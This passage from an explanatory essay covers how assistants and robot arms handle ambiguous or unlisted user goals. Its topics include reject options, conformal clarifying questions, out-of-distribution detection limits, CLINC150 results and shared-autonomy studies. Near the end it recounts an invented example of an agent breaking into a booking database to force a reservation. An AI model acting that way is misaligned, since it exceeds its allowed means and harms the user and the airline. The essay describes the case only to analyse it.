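The assistant therefore needs both the probability of the best goal, which mostly determines whether it should act, and the probability that any known goal is right, which determines whether it should ask a question or refer the user to a member of staff. For the ticket transfer, asking is only slightly better than declining, and it would be worse if the question were slightly more annoying.

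### Risk and coverage

The threshold also affects the assistant's coverage, which is the share of requests on which it acts, and its risk, which is the share of those requests it gets wrong. Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from a target coverage in *CHASE*, a study of when a program should commit to a reading of an ambiguous video. To act on 80 per cent of cases, they set the threshold at the score that 20 per cent of their validation cases fall below, and the program abstains on anything lower.

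Suppose a travel assistant receives 1,000 requests. It is more than 99 per cent confident about 600 of them and would get 3 of those wrong. It is between 80 and 99 per cent confident about another 250 and would get 22 wrong. It would get 70 of the remaining 150 wrong. In the last two columns, the assistant asks a question whenever it doesn't act, and each question carries a penalty of 0.2.

| Acts when confidence exceeds | Coverage | Risk | False rejections | Total cost if an error costs 1 | Total cost if an error costs 50 |
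|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9.5% | 0 | 95 | 4,750 |
| 80% | 85% | 2.9% | 80 | **55** | 1,280 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.5% | 308 | 83 | **230** |

A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. It shows which combinations of the two are possible, but to choose between them, developers need to know how harmful a wrong action is compared with a refusal. With these figures, a 99 per cent threshold is too cautious for seat choices but far better than an 80 per cent threshold for cancellations.

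*Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to identify the score that gives the best possible curve. This score is the probability of seeing an input among the cases the classifier gets right, divided by the probability of seeing that input among the cases it gets wrong. Accepting the inputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest risk at any given coverage. Any other score that puts the inputs in the same order does equally well, so a confidence score can be inaccurate as a probability and still produce an excellent curve. This is difficult to apply to an assistant because the cases it gets wrong include unfamiliar requests, and its developers may have no examples of those.

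### Why confidence can miss an unfamiliar request

A threshold on ordinary confidence works well for the vague request to change a booking, because two known goals share the probability, neither reaches 80 per cent, and the assistant asks. The threshold can fail for the ticket transfer because the classifier's normalised figure is only the probability of "cancel" given that the user wants one of the listed goals.

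Suppose the classifier gives "cancel" 99 per cent if the user's goal is on the list, but 3 per cent of the requests the classifier scores like this one have goals off the list. "Cancel" then has a 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96 per cent, chance of being right. That is enough for an action with a threshold of 80 per cent, such as a seat choice, but too low for the cancellation, which has an expected loss of about 2, against 0.2 for a question. The developers can't solve this by demanding more confidence, because even if the classifier gave "cancel" 100 per cent, the chance of being right would be 97 per cent, below the 99.6 per cent needed to cancel. The assistant could cancel without asking only if fewer than 4 in 1,000 such requests had goals off the list.

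Hendrickx and colleagues connect the two kinds of rejection with two ways of building a rejector, the part of a program that decides when to abstain. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output, usually its confidence, which makes ambiguity rejection possible. A separated rejector filters each input before it reaches the classifier. It typically serves only for novelty rejection, because it can only compare the input with the training data. It has no information about the classifier's mistakes, so it would let through an ordinary message that the classifier often gets wrong.

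An assistant that faces both problems needs both kinds of information. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for combining them. ("Out-of-distribution" inputs are those that come from a different source than the training data, as unfamiliar requests do.) Under this rule a classifier accepts an input *x* when

$$r(x) + \mu\, g(x) \le \lambda$$

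Here *r*(*x*) is the expected error if the goal is on the list, and *g*(*x*) is how many times more probable the input is among unfamiliar requests than among familiar ones. The numbers μ and λ set how much novelty counts and how strict the rule is overall. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) assigns separate penalties to abstaining on a familiar input and accepting a novel one. An airline could then set a high penalty for acting on unfamiliar requests without making its assistant abstain as readily when a request could mean either a date change or a seat choice.

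The rule is only as good as the estimate of *g*(*x*). *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) found that two scores together beat a single score on every image dataset tested, but the gain was much smaller when the novel images resembled familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more fundamentally that many detectors measure something other than novelty. Some measure uncertainty, and others measure distance from the training data as the classifier represents it. "I need to change my Friday booking" produces high uncertainty although both likely goals are known, and "Bin my Friday flight, would you?" may be far from any training example although it is a plain cancellation. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch.

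### Clarifying questions with a guarantee

When an assistant does ask, it has to decide which goals to offer. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, use a statistical method called conformal prediction to build a question that includes the user's true goal at a rate the developers choose in advance. It works with any intent classifier and requires no retraining:

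1. The developers set aside some messages whose goals they know, called the calibration set. They give each message a score of one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true goal, so a high score means a bad miss.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 5 per cent, and find the score that about 95 per cent of the calibration messages do not exceed. With 99 messages, this is the 95th-lowest score.
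3. For a new message, the program computes the same score for every known goal and keeps the goals that do not exceed the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.93, so the program keeps every goal with a probability of at least 7 per cent. For the vague request, it might keep "change a date" at 52 per cent and "choose a seat" at 44 per cent, and drop "cancel" at 4 per cent. A language model then turns the two remaining goals into the question "A different date or a different seat?" The assistant acts without asking if only one goal remains, and if too many remain, it asks the user to rephrase or transfers her to a person. Den Hengst and colleagues advise against offering more than seven options.

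The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the new message could just as well have been one of the calibration messages. The new message's score for its true goal is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit. The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one produces longer questions.

However, the guarantee applies to the average over all messages and to the options offered, not to the actions taken. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, analyse this difference for classifiers with two possible answers. A set with both answers is always correct and an empty set is always an error, so most of the errors can end up in the sets with one answer, where the program acts. If the overall error rate is 5 per cent, 40 per cent of the sets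 contain one answer and none are empty, the program is wrong 12.5 per cent of the times it acts. Developers would therefore be mistaken to read "95 per cent" as the reliability of the assistant's actions.

The guarantee does not hold if the true goal is not on the list. No set of known goals can contain a ticket transfer, whatever error rate the developers choose. If the program gives "cancel" 90 per cent and the other two goals 5 per cent each, it keeps only "cancel" and cancels the ticket without asking. The developers cannot detect this problem from the calibration set because every message in it has a known goal. If 3 per cent of real messages are unfamiliar and the rest resemble the calibration set, a promised rate of 95 per cent falls to about 92 per cent overall and to zero for the unfamiliar messages.

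An empty set could in principle reveal an unfamiliar request. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as novelty rejection, because no answer has enough confidence. They interpret a set with both answers as ambiguity rejection. But an empty set can reveal an unfamiliar request only if the score can be bad for every goal at once. With three goals and normalised probabilities, the best goal always has at least 33 per cent, so a limit of 7 per cent never produces an empty set.

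Den Hengst and colleagues also tried treating a long list of remaining goals as a sign that a request is out of scope. On one of two datasets, this failed almost completely until they tuned the settings with examples of out-of-scope requests. They note that the tuned settings would produce more and longer questions in ordinary use, so users whose requests the assistant could have handled would have more work to do.

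### Limits on recognising unfamiliar requests

The two-score rule and the tuned version of conformal prediction both rely on some knowledge of what unfamiliar requests look like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program could learn to detect novel inputs without that knowledge. The program trains only on familiar examples and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm that, in every situation under consideration, gets as close as one likes to the best result its type of model can achieve as the training data grows.

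If the situations include every possible kind of familiar and novel input, detection is not learnable with any model that can do more than give every input the same verdict. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can express either a familiar goal or a novel one. Suppose that every user writes only "I can't fly on Friday". Some want to cancel, which is a known goal, and the rest want something that isn't on the list of known goals. Accepting the message as familiar is wrong for the second group, and rejecting it is wrong for the first. The better choice depends on which group is larger, but the training examples contain only familiar requests, so they give no information about the groups' relative sizes. More data of the same kind can't help, because it only confirms that people who want to cancel write this sentence.

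Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for models that can accept infinitely many different inputs but draw only boundaries of limited complexity, including many ordinary neural networks. A longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for programs that only rank inputs from most to least familiar. A ranking has no threshold, so the problem does not come from choosing a bad one.

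For one standard type of neural network, detecting unfamiliar inputs that don't overlap with familiar ones is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of limited length are finite in number, so the theorem technically allows detection to be learned for them. But the simplest program that could do this would accept only messages that appeared word for word in its training data. It would work with enough data, but until then it would avoid wrong actions by falsely rejecting almost every new phrasing, such as "Could you shift me to Saturday?"

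Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theorems too pessimistic about practice, since detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. They use a weaker standard that lets the amount of training data a program needs vary from one situation to another. Even under this standard, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs doesn't guarantee that a program can learn to tell them apart, but a known minimum distance between them does. The program can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects familiar inputs less often as the training examples fill up the familiar region.

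An assistant's ability to detect unfamiliar requests depends on whether its classifier places them far from known ones. "I can't fly on Friday. Please cancel my ticket" and "I can't fly on Friday. Please pass my ticket to my sister" share most of their words, but a classifier that represents meaning well might still place them far apart. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network can create this kind of separation, and suggest that practical methods may succeed because benchmarks happen to have it. Success on a benchmark with easily distinguished inputs is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect unfamiliar requests that resemble known ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

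*SCOD* (2024) gives a method for learning a good rule from familiar data plus an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel inputs. It calls attempts to learn one from familiar data alone, without assumptions, "futile". An airline already has such a mixture in its log of real messages. If messages about relatives make up 0.1 per cent of the training examples and 1 per cent of the log, the excess may come from people who want something unlisted, and the airline can find this out without sorting the messages. The comparison works only if the training examples are typical of familiar requests. If the developers wrote them all in tidy sentences, an ordinary cancellation with two spelling mistakes would also look novel.

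### When nobody knows the costs

All of these calculations depend on costs that nobody knows. A wrong cancellation hardly matters to a passenger with a refundable ticket on a half-empty flight, but it may be a disaster for one who had the last seat on a flight to a funeral, and the assistant can't tell which passenger it is talking to. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) acknowledges that the cost of abstaining is hard to define in some applications and sets out two alternatives. Developers can cap the risk and maximise coverage, for example by acting on as many requests as possible while getting at most 1 per cent wrong. Or they can set a minimum coverage, such as 85 per cent if the airline's staff can handle only the other 15 per cent of requests, and minimise the risk. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) learns a separate threshold for each class without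 requiring developers to specify a cost or a target.

Developers who use these methods still decide, in effect, how bad an error is compared with a needless question, even if they never state it. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 80 per cent is right if an error is as bad as 5 needless questions, and a threshold of 99 per cent is right if it is as bad as 100. Writing the comparison down makes it easier for others to object. A single cap on risk can also hide a bad distribution of errors. An assistant with an overall risk of 1 per cent might handle every seat choice correctly and make all its mistakes on cancellations, so each action should have its own limit. If developers measure the risk only on test messages with known goals, the real risk will be higher. For example, if 3 per cent of the requests the assistant acts on are unfamiliar, a measured risk of 1 per cent becomes about 4 per cent.

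Developers often need only a rough estimate of how much worse one error is than the other. When the chance of a mistake is 4 per cent, asking is better than cancelling if a wrong cancellation is worse than 25 needless questions. Most passengers would probably agree that it is, so developers do not need to work out whether it is as bad as 250 questions or 5,000. Differences between users matter more when asking and acting are about equally good, as with a date change that is free on some tickets and expensive on others. In such cases the assistant could look up the fare conditions, or let frequent travellers choose how often it asks.

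The airline can also reduce the cost of a mistake. If it holds a cancelled seat for an hour and the assistant says "I took this as a cancellation. Reply 'undo' to get your ticket back", a mistake might cost the user 2 instead of 50, and the threshold for acting would fall from 99.6 to 90 per cent. The lower threshold is safe only if the user learns within the hour what the assistant did.

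## Experiments with systems whose goals are listed in advance

Researchers can study misreading most cleanly in a system whose goals they have listed. They know which requests are not on the list, so they can count how many of these the system recognises as unfamiliar and how many it mistakes for a listed goal. Most such systems are narrow, like the travel assistant. Some sort short messages into categories, and others help a person steer a robot arm towards one of a few objects.

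### Text classifiers in 2019

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150, a test dataset that researchers still use. It has 22,500 queries that each express one of 150 goals, from moving money between accounts to asking whether rice is still safe after three days in the fridge. Another 1,200 queries are out of scope, meaning that they match none of these goals. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so an out-of-scope query such as "how are my sports teams doing" looks much like the rest. Some out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who were trying to write a query for a listed goal. Others came from prompts about unlisted topics, but only about 69 per cent of the resulting queries were actually out of scope, so people who knew all 150 goals had to check them.

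The researchers then trained seven classifiers and tried several ways of making them reject queries. They either added "out of scope" as a 151st goal, with 100 or 250 training examples, or rejected any query whose most likely goal had a probability below a threshold. The table shows four of the seven classifiers. DialogFlow (from Google) and Rasa are platforms for building assistants, the MLP is a simple neural network, and BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words. The accuracy figures come from the version with 100 out-of-scope examples.

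| Classifier | Accuracy on listed goals | Out-of-scope queries caught, 100 examples | Caught, threshold | Caught, 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogFlow | 91.7% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 28.5% |
| Rasa | 91.5% | 45.3% | 31.2% | 66.0% |
| MLP | 93.5% | 47.4% | 49.1% | 53.9% |
| BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% | 52.3% | 59.2% |

With 100 examples, DialogFlow chose the right goal for more than nine in ten queries that matched a listed goal, but it also assigned a listed goal to 86 per cent of out-of-scope queries, which matched none. A developer who tested it only on listed goals would not have seen this problem. Accuracy on listed goals was also a poor predictor of how well a classifier recognised out-of-scope queries. In this version, BERT was the most accurate on listed goals but recognised fewer out-of-scope queries than the MLP. No classifier in the study recognised more than 66 per cent of out-of-scope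 queries under any condition.

The thresholds performed erratically. When Larson and colleagues halved the training examples for the listed goals, the share of out-of-scope queries that Rasa's threshold caught fell from 31 per cent to 1 per cent. They had chosen each threshold by its overall score on a validation set in which only 100 of 3,100 queries were out of scope, so missing all 100 would have lowered the score only slightly.

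Halving the number of training examples for the listed goals helped most classifiers with a 151st goal, for out-of-scope queries, catch more of those queries. FastText, one of the simplest, caught 23 per cent of them, up from 10 per cent, but its accuracy on listed goals fell from 89 to 84.5 per cent. Out-of-scope examples now made up a larger share of its training data, which probably made it more likely to reject any query.

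In a two-stage version, a classifier first decided whether a query was in scope. The researchers trained it either on fewer in-scope queries or with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added as examples of what to reject. The Wikipedia sentences helped the three simplest classifiers and hurt the two strongest. The MLP caught 32 per cent of out-of-scope queries with them and 53 per cent with the smaller training set. Wikipedia sentences look very little like "create a contact labeled mom", so learning to reject them may not help a classifier much in rejecting requests like that.

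### A language model with an "out of scope" option

These results are now outdated, since developers can list the goals in a large language model's prompt. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the prompt lists the goals, defines an out-of-scope label and includes the preceding conversation. The model answers with a goal or the label, so it needs no separate detector. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) gives the CLINC150 goals to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a similar way, without training it on any examples.

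In *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026), GPT-5-mini classified the CLINC150 test queries using a description of each category. It could also answer "Out of scope" if a text was "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". It gave that answer for 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and, wrongly, for 96 of the 4,500 in-scope queries.

This result is far better than any in the 2019 study, but the two tests differ. Löwe and Silcock were studying how to sort texts into groups nobody has defined, so their classifier didn't use the original 150 goals. Instead, a team of language-model agents read samples of the test queries and wrote its own categories. The team was told roughly how many to make and that some queries would fit none. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so the models may have been trained on its queries.

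In another run of the same system, the agents found patterns among the out-of-scope queries and made categories for them, such as general knowledge and household advice. The classifier then put 711 of the 1,000 queries into a category, so it caught at most 289 as out of scope. By the dataset's labels, all 711 are errors, but a classifier that puts a trivia question under "trivia" has identified it correctly. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the assistant can answer trivia questions. The share of unfamiliar requests that a system catches is therefore hard to interpret without its list of categories.

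Some of the dataset's labels are also doubtful. CLINC150 marks "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope, although weather is one of its 150 goals. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as requests to change a PIN, and three about a lost school report card are labeled as being about a lost bank card. Löwe and Silcock consider "Out of scope" the better answer for these eight, so at least a few of the 96 rejections counted as wrong were correct.

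In one real error, the classifier assigned "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" to a category for checking the current balance of rewards, although a rate is not a balance. In another, it assigned "restart my newspaper delivery for monday" to a category for placing orders. The language model had an explicit way to decline, but it chose this category even though it was described in the model's written reasoning as only the "closest" fit.

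The classifier also made the opposite error, rejecting requests that fit a known goal. "how can i unfreeze my bank account" belongs with questions about blocked accounts, but the classifier rejected it because the machine-generated description covered only questions about *why* an account was blocked. It also rejected "sorry i missed that" because it read the message as an apology, when the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself. A better description would fix the first error, but fixing the second requires the classifier to understand an indirect request.

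### Why many rejections are mistaken

In this test, 18 per cent of the queries were out of scope. If unfamiliar requests are rarer in use, a larger share of the assistant's rejections will be mistaken, even if the classifier performs just as well. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests and 3 per cent of them, or 300, are off its list. At the rates Löwe and Silcock found, it correctly rejects about 267 of these and misreads 33. It also wrongly rejects 2.1 per cent of the other 9,700, or about 207 requests. About 44 per cent of its 474 rejections are therefore mistaken.

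| Share of requests off the list | Caught | Misread | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 11 | 211 | 70% |
| 3% | 267 | 33 | 207 | 44% |
| 10% | 891 | 109 | 192 | 18% |
| 18%, as in the test | 1,620 | 198 | 175 | 10% |

Many of the requests this assistant rejects are ones it could have handled. Whether the rejections are still worthwhile depends on how much harm they cause compared with wrong actions. Suppose each rejection causes the user 0.5 units of harm, the figure used earlier for declining a request, and the assistant otherwise handles every listed request correctly. If a wrong action causes 1 unit, the "out of scope" option reduces total harm only slightly, from 300 units to 270. If a wrong action causes 50 units, as with an irreversible cancellation, the option reduces the total from 15,000 to about 1,890.

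The option also makes it safer to act on accepted requests. It reduces the share that are off the list from 30 in 1,000 to about 3.5 in 1,000. That is just under the limit of 4 in 1,000 for cancelling a ticket without asking, but it is an average over all the requests the assistant acts on. The 33 off-list requests it still accepts are likely to closely resemble a known goal, so the rate could be much higher among messages that look like cancellations.

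### Measuring how well a known goal fits

A classifier's "out of scope" option can mark a request as unfamiliar, but it doesn't show how poorly the request fits the known goals. In robotics, researchers can often measure the fit directly. Zurek and colleagues studied shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm, the robot infers where she is heading, and the arm follows a mixture of her command and the robot's own. This helps if she is reaching for something on the robot's list of goals, but otherwise the robot pulls the arm towards something else.

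The robot describes each known goal θ by a cost function *C*, a number that grows as a path becomes worse for that goal. For reaching an object, the cost can be the arm's distance from the object, summed over every step of the path. The robot then assumes that people usually choose low-cost paths but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(\text{path})}$$

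The number β controls how closely the robot expects the person to follow the best path. If β is large, the robot expects her to hardly deviate from it, and if β is zero, the robot treats every path as equally likely. Earlier methods usually fixed β at 1. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate β separately for each goal from the person's movements, and call the result situational confidence.

To do this, the robot works out how much the movement so far has cost her if θ is her goal. It adds the cost of her path up to now to the cost of the best way to finish from here, and subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The result is her excess cost, *E*. A person heading straight for the object has an excess cost near zero, and a person going elsewhere has a large one. After *t* time steps with an arm that can move in *k* independent ways, the logarithm of the probability of her movement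 is approximately

$$-\beta E_\theta + \frac{tk}{2}\log\beta + \text{constant}$$

The value of β that makes this as large as possible is

$$\hat{\beta}_\theta = \frac{tk}{2E_\theta}$$

So the less effort per step the person has wasted for that goal, the higher the situational confidence. Dividing by time matters because even a good operator accumulates small errors. The version in the experiments also adds a constant to *E* to keep the estimate finite when someone moves perfectly.

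An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary belief. An arm with seven joints (*k* = 7) has a green goal and a purple goal on its list, but the user is steering towards a red one. After ten steps, her excess cost is 70 for green and 140 for purple, so situational confidence is 0.5 for green and 0.25 for purple. Normalising compares the two goals only with each other, so with β fixed at 1 and equal priors, the odds in favour of green are about *e*^70 to 1, which is practically certain. If she continues like this for another ten steps, both excess costs double. The situational confidence figures stay the same, while the odds for green rise to *e*^140 to 1.

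The same thing happened when Zurek and colleagues gave their system a computed path that led efficiently to an unlisted goal. Belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, and a robot that used this belief to share control would have given the user no control. But confidence in every known goal stayed low. This was a calculation with an ideal path and no user, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real movements trigger it.

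The robot uses situational confidence to decide how much control to take. If confidence in the most likely goal is below 1, the user has full control. Otherwise, her share is 1 divided by that confidence. In the example, she keeps full control. If she had been heading for green with an excess cost of 7, confidence would have been 5, and the robot would have supplied 80 per cent of the command. When confidence is below a set threshold for every goal, the robot concludes that a goal is missing. It can then ask the user to demonstrate what she wants, learn a cost function from her demonstrations and add it to the list.

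### What happened when people steered the arm

Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people aged 20 to 30, ten of them men and most with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, participants used a keyboard to control a simulated arm. They had to reach a known goal, reach an unknown goal, and, in the hardest task, pour out a cup at an unknown location. They did the tasks with no assistance, with a standard method that takes over as the arm nears the predicted goal, and with the confidence-based method. Before each task, they saw the path they were meant to follow. The researchers measured error as the squared difference from that path and effort as the number of key presses.

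For the known goal, the confidence-based method did about as well as the standard one, so its readiness to reduce assistance did little harm. Error and effort were both significantly lower than without assistance.

For the two unknown tasks, participants made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the confidence-based method than with the standard one. The path to the unknown goal passed close to a known goal, so the standard method pulled the arm towards the known goal while the user resisted. The confidence-based robot recognised that the goal was unfamiliar and did almost nothing, and its results were practically the same as with no assistance.

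Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task, and the robot learned a cost function for it. With the new goal on the list, the robot's assistance reduced the effort of reaching it but not the error. For pouring, which was harder to do by hand, assistance reduced effort and made the movement smoother.

Smoothness could be misleading, however. Before the robot had learned to pour, the standard method produced smoother movements on that task than the alternatives. The researchers said this was because it forced people to the wrong place, where they couldn't pour. Someone evaluating an assistant could make the same mistake by measuring how quickly conversations end, since an assistant that wrongly cancels a ticket and reports success can end one very quickly.

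The users' ratings have a similar limitation. The survey asked users whether the robot had understood them, reduced their effort and given useful help. On the unknown tasks, every method scored poorly until the robot had learned the new goal, including the method that had rightly handed back control. People don't rate a robot as helpful for not interfering, even when interfering would be worse. Training an assistant on such ratings alone would do little to teach it to hold back.

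The study's sample of eleven people was small. Its standard method relied on distance, not normalised belief, so it did not test the exact failure in the computed example on users. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very clumsy operator heading for a known goal might look like someone pursuing an unknown one.

Newer systems can build their list of goals from camera images. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) compares such a system with one that is given a list, sometimes incomplete or inaccurate, in a study with 18 people and a real robot arm. A list built from images can include an object that the designers forgot, but detecting a cup doesn't show that someone wants to pour from it. The robot in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) also infers a finite set of goals from the scene, picks the most likely one and takes more control as its confidence grows.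 One of its displays puts a box around every candidate object and shows a score for each. The scores only rank the candidates, but a user who sees no box around the object she wants can tell that the robot has missed it.

### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. In the 2018 study by Bobu and colleagues, described earlier, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body while it carries a cup. The robot's model doesn't include distance from people, but the push also lowers the arm, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

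To detect this, the robot asks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change it noticed. It computes the smallest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. If she pushed mostly sideways, a much smaller downward push would have done the job, so she probably wanted something else. The confidence estimate again divides by the wasted effort:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

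Here *u* is her push, *u*\* is the most efficient one, and *k* is the number of dimensions in which she can push.

In the first experiment, twelve people deliberately pushed the robot's arm to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup, and the robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. Bobu and colleagues then changed which of these features were on the robot's list and ran their method on the recordings, so the same push could concern a listed feature in one analysis and an unlisted one in another. The method's confidence was significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person meant to correct. Pushes meant to correct an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

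In a second experiment, 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. In some tasks it carried the cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When it didn't, the confidence-based method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a method that learned from every correction, and its estimates fluctuated less. When it did, the two methods did not differ significantly.

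Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence-based method; for example, they had less need to undo the effects of their own corrections. They did not find the method significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. In the steering study too, recognising an unknown goal prevented harm but did not get the user what she wanted.

The longer 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues shows where the check fails. Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's model covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right preference for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't cover, the robot had low confidence in every preference in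 its model.

Then the researchers changed the starting position. Some people who were protecting their clothes now also happened to keep the cup clear of the laptop, and after one such demonstration the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. The true goal was missing from the robot's list, but a known goal explained the movement well, so checking the fit could not reveal the error. Other people took a direct route past the laptop, and the robot had low confidence after those demonstrations. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence in the laptop explanation but did not eliminate it.

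The check could also reject a known goal. The robot's formula for staying close to the table favoured lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually because that feels more natural. The robot therefore treated a single demonstration as poor evidence for the right preference, and identified that preference clearly only after seeing all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell an incomplete list of goals from a wrong model of how people act.

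### What carries over to language

The laptop result applies most directly, since the user who wanted credit for her ticket but wrote like someone cancelling poses the same problem. The steering study also suggests that an assistant should get recognition for stepping back, but that its developers should not expect this recognition to come from users.

The formula carries over much less well to chat models. The robot can measure wasted effort because it has a cost function for each goal and can compute the best path for comparison. A chat model has no obvious equivalent. One could use the improbability of a message as a measure of effort, but "Cancel my Friday flight" is far more probable than "My mother's ill, so I'm afraid I won't be needing Friday's seat after all", although both ask for a cancellation. The extra words in the longer message aren't wasted, because the user is explaining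 her reason, and there is no agreed "best message" to compare it with.

Even in robotics, a confidence of 5 has no universal meaning. Bobu and colleagues point out that doubling all the preference weights and halving β leaves the robot's predictions unchanged. They fix the size of the weights and suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated paths. The developers of a chat assistant would have to calibrate the threshold on sample messages, and would again need to know what unfamiliar requests look like.

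Löwe and Silcock's classifier offers a rougher substitute, since a language model can compare a request with a written description of each goal and identify what doesn't match. This check doesn't penalise long messages or odd phrasing. But the newspaper example shows that a model can identify a poor fit and still act on the poorly fitting goal, whereas the robot's formula automatically reduces control when the fit is poor.

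The robot arm can also share control with its user by degrees, whereas the travel assistant either cancels a ticket or doesn't. The arm's user feels a wrong pull at once and can resist it. When the robot lets go, she finishes the task in front of it, and it can learn from what she does. A user turned away by the travel assistant rings the airline instead, so the assistant learns nothing about transfers unless someone passes on what happened in that call.

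All of these methods also need a list of goals. The robot can conclude that a goal is missing only after checking every goal it knows. Checking takes little time when the list is two objects on a table or three airline tools. A general-purpose assistant would first have to work out what belongs on the list.

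## Whether a general-purpose assistant still has a limited set of goals

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no written list of goals, but it may still have a limited set of them.

### Why the limit may have gone

The travel assistant gave a ticket transfer a probability of zero because its last step had no option for one. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. So it could write any sentence, including "You'd like your sister to have the ticket". Many products discard the least likely tokens before choosing, which can rule out a sentence in practice, but developers don't have to think of ticket transfers beforehand.

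A language model doesn't need examples of each goal either. It has learned from text about tickets, sisters and handing things over, and it can combine what it learned, just as it can write a packing list in limericks even if no one has asked for one before. It can also treat an answer like "My sister should have it" as a new description of what the user wants, instead of scoring it against three goals.

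Some assistants can make the tools they lack. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, an essay on AI agents that carry out requests in unwanted ways, describes how the researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. The agent found the bug after opening browsers, writing a screenshot tool, building a page that reproduced the problem and setting up a local web server to take measurements.

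If this view is right, a language model that cancels the ticket has made an ordinary mistake, through carelessness or missing information, and better models should make fewer such mistakes.

### Habits, tools and instructions

The opposite view is that training, tools and a product's instructions can each narrow the choice again.

A model learns which tasks usually go with which wording, so if a certain kind of question has nearly always called for a calculation, the model is likely to calculate even when the user wants something else. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) calls this "cognitive inertia" and tests for it with 1,012 questions that go against common training habits. One question describes a car in the style of a physics problem, giving its tyre diameter, drag coefficient and acceleration. It states that the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, then asks for the car's weight.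 Claude Opus 4 set up an equation of motion, solved it and answered about 91 kilograms.

Few people would ask such a question, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the questions are useful in themselves. They compare the questions to items in an IQ test. But in the car question, as in the message about the sister, most of the wording points to a familiar task and a small part shows that the user wants something else.

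An assistant's tools limit what it can do even when it understands the request. Schneier on Security stresses the role of the harness, the ordinary code around a model that controls when the model is used and which tools it can reach, and argues that developers should test model and harness together. With different harnesses, the same model could have three possible actions at an airline and thousands on a programmer's laptop.

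More general tools loosen this limit, as they did for Willison's scroll bar, but they bring another danger. In one of the essay's invented examples, an agent finds a flight sold out and breaks into the booking database to force a reservation. That agent understands what its user wants but pursues it by means she would never accept, whereas the travel assistant uses an acceptable tool to do something she doesn't want.

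Companies that build products on a language model also usually write instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The airline might write, "You help passengers cancel bookings, change dates and choose seats." These instructions set out what the model may do, but they are also evidence of what passengers are likely to want, so a sensible reader would expect a cancellation more than without them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, gives a developer's instructions more authority than a user's, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

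This limit is probably the easiest to remove. The airline could add, "If a passenger wants anything else, say that you can't do it and give our phone number." This instruction would work much like the "none of these" option.

### The incentive to guess

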